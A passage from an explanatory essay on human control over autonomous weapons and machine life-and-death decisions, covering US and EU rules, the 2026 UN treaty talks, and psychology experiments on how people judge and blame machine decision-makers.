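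The 2023 wording may not last, since the presidential memorandum that CSIS describes gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for the update to tighten the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which could lead to dangerous mistakes in deployment.

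American practice may be changing faster than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", an assurance that depends on which decisions the Pentagon regards as critical.

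Congress may also require the military to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to a June 2026 committee draft described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An officer who is assigned this responsibility also needs the information and time to exercise it. If the military reads the phrase only as a rule about whom to blame, it will create the crumple zone that Elish describes. Because the draft also covers design, it allows a better reading, that the military must build systems an officer can fairly be held responsible for.

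Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

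These duties would give the doctor much of what she needs for meaningful control, and they come closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions than the American wording does. But they don't set a minimum time for each decision, and they don't require a hospital to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which is the evidence Green wants. Telling a doctor about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, given the experiment in which doctors trained to use AI still did worse when its advice contained planted errors.

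The strictest part of Article 14 concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. But the Act excludes systems that are only for military, defence or national security use. An army could therefore use a match to choose whom to kill without breaking the Act, even though a European police force may need two people to check the same kind of match before officers stop a suspect. The laws of war would still require the army to do what is feasible to verify a target, but they don't specify how many people must check.

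### The dispute over a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of experts agreed on elements for a possible new instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair summarising them at a meeting that month. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human control and judgement, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Italy's delegate said people may exercise control directly or indirectly, which would allow control by a commander who never sees the target.

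The final text was weaker than the draft. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Greek-language summary of a Washington Post report, attributes much of this to pressure from the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, said negotiators had removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The negotiators also narrowed the text from international law in general to the laws of war, and cut a reference to ethical concerns.

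Those cuts matter for the tracing condition. If a commander can't predict how a weapon will behave, and nobody can find out afterwards why it struck, we can't trace the strike to someone who understood what she was doing. The chair said the measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand how these weapons will be used and what effects to expect. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and Austria's complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute.

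Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed an earlier draft's statement that machines cannot take over human responsibility. This principle rules out the machine, one of Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility, but it doesn't help a court decide which human is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the experts' text puts no responsibility on the companies that build the systems. He wants both these companies and states that use unpredictable weapons to be liable.

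The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that depend less on finding someone to blame afterwards. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would get hold of them.

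For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to normal service. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning and full of civilians by evening, whereas a tank remains a military object. Under this rule, a commander's reasons for using the weapon would be more likely to still hold when it struck, even if she didn't approve each attack. The rule would not protect a tank crew who had surrendered, and it would prohibit some lawful attacks that a careful human could make.

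*Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian summary of Newsweek's reporting, describes why the United States opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. American officials argue that the laws of war already cover these weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. They add that states can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that joined it.

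The last point is true of any treaty. The argument about speed is harder to reconcile with the American proposal to spend five years on non-binding guidelines. The argument about civilians is close to Arkin's and is still missing the same evidence. Existing law does apply to the commander who launches a drone, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that prosecutors could rarely use it against her.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He accepted that human control helps armies obey the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. On this view, a state could decide that 20 seconds is enough. India's delegate asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring the different threats that countries face.

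The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with the two-year compromise mentioned earlier. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a few could block the majority.

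The Red Cross regretted what it called a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before, as Anews reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the UN process. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) recalls that governments frustrated by slow progress on landmines left that process and wrote the Ottawa Convention, which bans them. The United States never ratified it but gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons might influence non-members in the same way, though they may be slower to give up a weapon they expect to decide future wars.

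## What people accept

Officials who insist on human control may be responding to public opinion as well as to arguments about responsibility. Psychologists study that opinion by describing the same decision to different groups of people and changing only who makes it.

### Ratings of humans and machines

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of online experiments with people in the United States and Canada. Participants usually read about either a human or a machine, then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean greater acceptance. About 240 people took part in each experiment in the table.

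| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses its target and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. In the drone story, the decision-maker fires at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

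The machine scored lower even when the operation succeeded. Bigman and Gray take this as evidence that people object to more than bad results. But one success doesn't show that a decision-maker is reliable, so participants could still have doubted that the machine would do well next time. In another drone experiment with 485 people, some read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. On average, a human decision-maker scored 1.63 points more than a machine, and a successful strike scored 0.71 more than a failed one.

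### Thought and feeling

Bigman and Gray suggest that people object to machines making these decisions partly because they think a machine lacks a full mind. Participants rated decision-makers on agency, which includes thinking and planning, and experience, which includes pain, fear and compassion. In the parole study, a machine scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while a human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Participants who saw less mind in the decision-maker also tended to find its decisions less acceptable, and this accounted statistically for much of the gap in acceptability between machines and humans.

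That is only a correlation, since people who already dislike machine decisions may rate the machine's mind lower. So in one experiment, the researchers had the machine either describe its emotions in an expressive voice or say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised its score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29). The researchers suggest that participants may have found an emotional machine creepy, but 1.95 may also have been too low to matter.

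Better evidence comes from an experiment that involved no machine. Participants read about a human colonel whose emotional capacity and ability to think and plan were each either high or low. They accepted his decisions more when either was higher. So people seem to want a decision-maker who can feel, although a colonel without compassion may worry them for reasons that don't apply to software.

### When the machine does better

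Bigman and Gray also told people how well each decision-maker performed. In one version, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a machine should decide on the child's surgery. When both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the machine. Bigman and Gray note that Kramer and colleagues reported a similar result the same year. Still, 28% preferred the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions would turn out badly for 25 patients in every 100, compared with five for the machine's.

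In another version, 482 people each rated only one decision-maker, either a machine or a doctor. They were all told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that the decision-maker they were rating succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate made no clear difference to the ratings of either the machine or the doctor. A machine with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance.

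These participants gave the better doctor no more credit than the better machine, so they were not simply ignoring evidence in the machine's favour. A success rate is hard to judge by itself. When people see the two options side by side, they can see that choosing the doctor means accepting more failures.

This helps explain why people often seem more hostile to machines in opinion polls than in experiments. The review *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a 2015 Monmouth University poll of 1,005 Americans, in which 65% thought it a bad idea for robotic nurses to diagnose bedridden patients and decide when to give them medicine. If pollsters give no error rates, people have to guess how good the machine is, and in 2015 few had seen an impressive one.

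People may still object to machines making life-and-death decisions even if the machines improve. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a 2026 survey, patients scored AI's usefulness and safety at 3.4 on a scale from 1 (opposed) to 5 (in favour). AI working autonomously, without a doctor responsible for its decisions, scored 1.9.

Polls and experiments about autonomous weapons can differ for the same reason. A poll might ask whether machines should be allowed to kill people. An experiment might give the error rates of a machine and a human pilot, or say that an enemy already has such weapons. Someone could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons in the poll and choose them in the experiment, because the poll is about a principle and the experiment is about what the person would give up for it. Bigman and Gray's drone studies fall in between, since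 they describe the result of one strike but give no error rates. The surgery result may not carry over to weapons anyway, because the operation is meant to help the child and a missile is not meant to help the person it hits.

### Withdrawing life support

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) found that people's dislike of machine decisions depends on what the machine decides. Their paper, *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. In the first, people read about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or a robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and participants rated whether the decision was morally right.

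Participants approved less of turning off life support when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did, but they approved equally of keeping it on. This pattern appeared among 628 English speakers and again among 301 Czech speakers, some of them recruited at science fiction conventions. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in approval among the English speakers.

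The gap also disappeared when a conscious patient asked to die, whether by lethal injection or removal of a respirator. People may therefore object most to a machine that ends the life of someone who hasn't asked to die. An earlier study by members of the same team fits this explanation. Participants approved equally of a human nurse who forced medication on a patient and one who respected his refusal, but they tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal.

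This explanation came after the results, though. Laakasuo and colleagues say that none of their predictions held consistently and that readers should treat the experiments as exploratory. In a University of Turku summary, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, Laakasuo says it is "still a scientific mystery" when the gap will appear.

Participants still approved less of ending life support when a doctor made the decision and the machine only gave a recommendation. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a machine, 32 a doctor alone and four the machine. The results seem opposed because the studies asked different questions. People can like the general idea of a doctor who consults a machine and still feel uneasy when she follows its advice to let a patient die.

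### Who gets the blame

Tossell and colleagues, who ran the experiment with military cadets, report that earlier research found people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. The difference shrinks when the robot has humanlike features.

Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and others in which a human or a machine could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants blamed the human more for sacrificing the one than for letting the five die. They blamed the machine about equally for either choice, although they thought its inaction was more wrong.

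One possible reason is that people expect a machine to decide by the number of lives saved. Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 people for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Participants expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning more inclined to choose whatever produces the best overall result. A machine that lets five people die would go against that expectation. But participants also distrusted advisers who reasoned this way, so meeting their expectation would not be enough to win their trust.

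In a later experiment by Malle's group, a human pilot or an AI drone received an order to launch a missile that might harm bystanders. Participants blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, while they blamed the drone equally either way. They also blamed the drone less than the pilot for disobeying. If people react this way outside the experiment, soldiers risk more blame for refusing an order than for carrying it out, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to be a check on unlawful killing.

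Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, predict that people will also blame robots more as robots become more autonomous, especially if the robots seem aware of their situation and able to act intentionally and freely. Even if they are right, that wouldn't show that a robot can deserve blame. A manufacturer could benefit from this blame, because anger at the robot may distract people from those who built and deployed it.

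### A moral Turing test

In a Turing test, people try to tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) applied this method to moral arguments in *A moral Turing test*. They collected yes-or-no answers with short justifications from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The answers covered 60 scenarios, ranging from whether to wait before buying a computer to whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Another 230 participants, 90% of them in Britain, each read about 45 answers, guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

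Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model's answers and 71% for the other's. In trivial cases, they agreed more with the answers people had written. In the most emotional dilemmas, such as the one on the bridge, they agreed more with the machines' answers. Yet in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

Both results can be true because participants often guessed the source wrong. Suppose a reader sees 100 human answers and 100 machine answers, and agrees with 50 of the human ones and 60 of the machine ones. She attributes 100 answers to each source, but of the 110 she agrees with, she attributes 65 to humans and 45 to machines. She therefore agrees with 65% of the answers she thinks humans wrote and 45% of those she thinks machines wrote.

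The experiment can't establish that people mark an argument down because they think a machine wrote it. Participants guessed the source themselves, so they may have decided that a machine had written an answer because they disagreed with it. Some evidence supports this. Words about weighing consequences, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement, and participants also treated such words as a sign of a machine, even though these models were no more utilitarian than the people were.

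To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign the labels "human" and "machine" at random. In Gaube's medical experiment, the researchers controlled the labels, and wrong advice misled doctors whichever label it carried. Garcia and colleagues warn that newer models might produce different results. For the more advanced of their two models, the effect of belief was not statistically significant in the most emotional dilemmas.

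### Hearings and explanations

People judge a decision partly by whether someone listened to them and gave them reasons, which psychologists call procedural fairness. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* tested something close to being listened to. Americans chose between a human doctor and a clinic that used AI for diagnosis, and 52.9% chose the doctor. Some read that clinic staff would spend 45 minutes learning about their lifestyle, values and goals, which multiplied the odds of choosing the clinic by 1.27. Reading that the AI was proven more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds by 1.48.

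Overall, 47% chose the clinic. The interview alone would raise that share to about 53%, and the proof of accuracy alone would raise it to about 57%. But the clinic's staff did the listening, so the experiment doesn't show that people would feel heard by a machine. Choosing a clinic is also much less serious than facing a machine that could sentence you to death.

People also seem more willing to accept a machine's decision when the machine can explain it. Laakasuo and colleagues found that the gap over life support arose partly because people thought the machine was less competent and less able to explain itself. They also cite interviews with 30 physicians, who were unwilling to accept an AI's decision without understanding the reasons for it. *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a study of patients' consent to surgery, cites research in which patients and health workers preferred an AI that could explain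 itself, even if it was slightly less accurate. The study's own participants generally thought consent obtained with an AI was valid, but less so than consent obtained by a clinician.

People may hold machines to a stricter standard here. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, people tend to believe they understand doctors' decisions better than a program's, yet doctors cannot fully explain their own gut feelings. An explanation can also make people more likely to accept a decision without making the decision better, as the model's citations may have done in the dermatology study.

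### Accepted and justified decisions

Even an accurate system may do little good if people reject it. Patients can avoid a hospital they don't trust, and doctors who distrust good advice will overrule it. Hospitals can use surveys and experiments to spot such problems early and find possible remedies, such as showing the machine's success rate beside the doctor's.

Studies of what people accept cannot show that a decision is justified. Bigman and Gray's participants favoured the more successful machine only when they compared it directly with a doctor, but the way the researchers asked did not change which was safer for the child being treated.

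People can also accept practices they shouldn't. Requiring an officer to approve every strike could reassure the public without saving any civilians. People might resist a fairer rule for allocating livers more than a trusted surgeon's private judgement, if they couldn't see which patients the surgeon passed over.

Acceptance has more moral weight when it comes from the person whose life is at stake. If a patient who understands the risks refuses to let a program guide his treatment, that is a strong reason not to use it, even if it is more accurate. A majority in a survey has no such authority over somebody else's life. Bigman and Gray's participants, for example, lived in the United States and Canada and were not at risk from the missile in their story, which fell on Baghdad.
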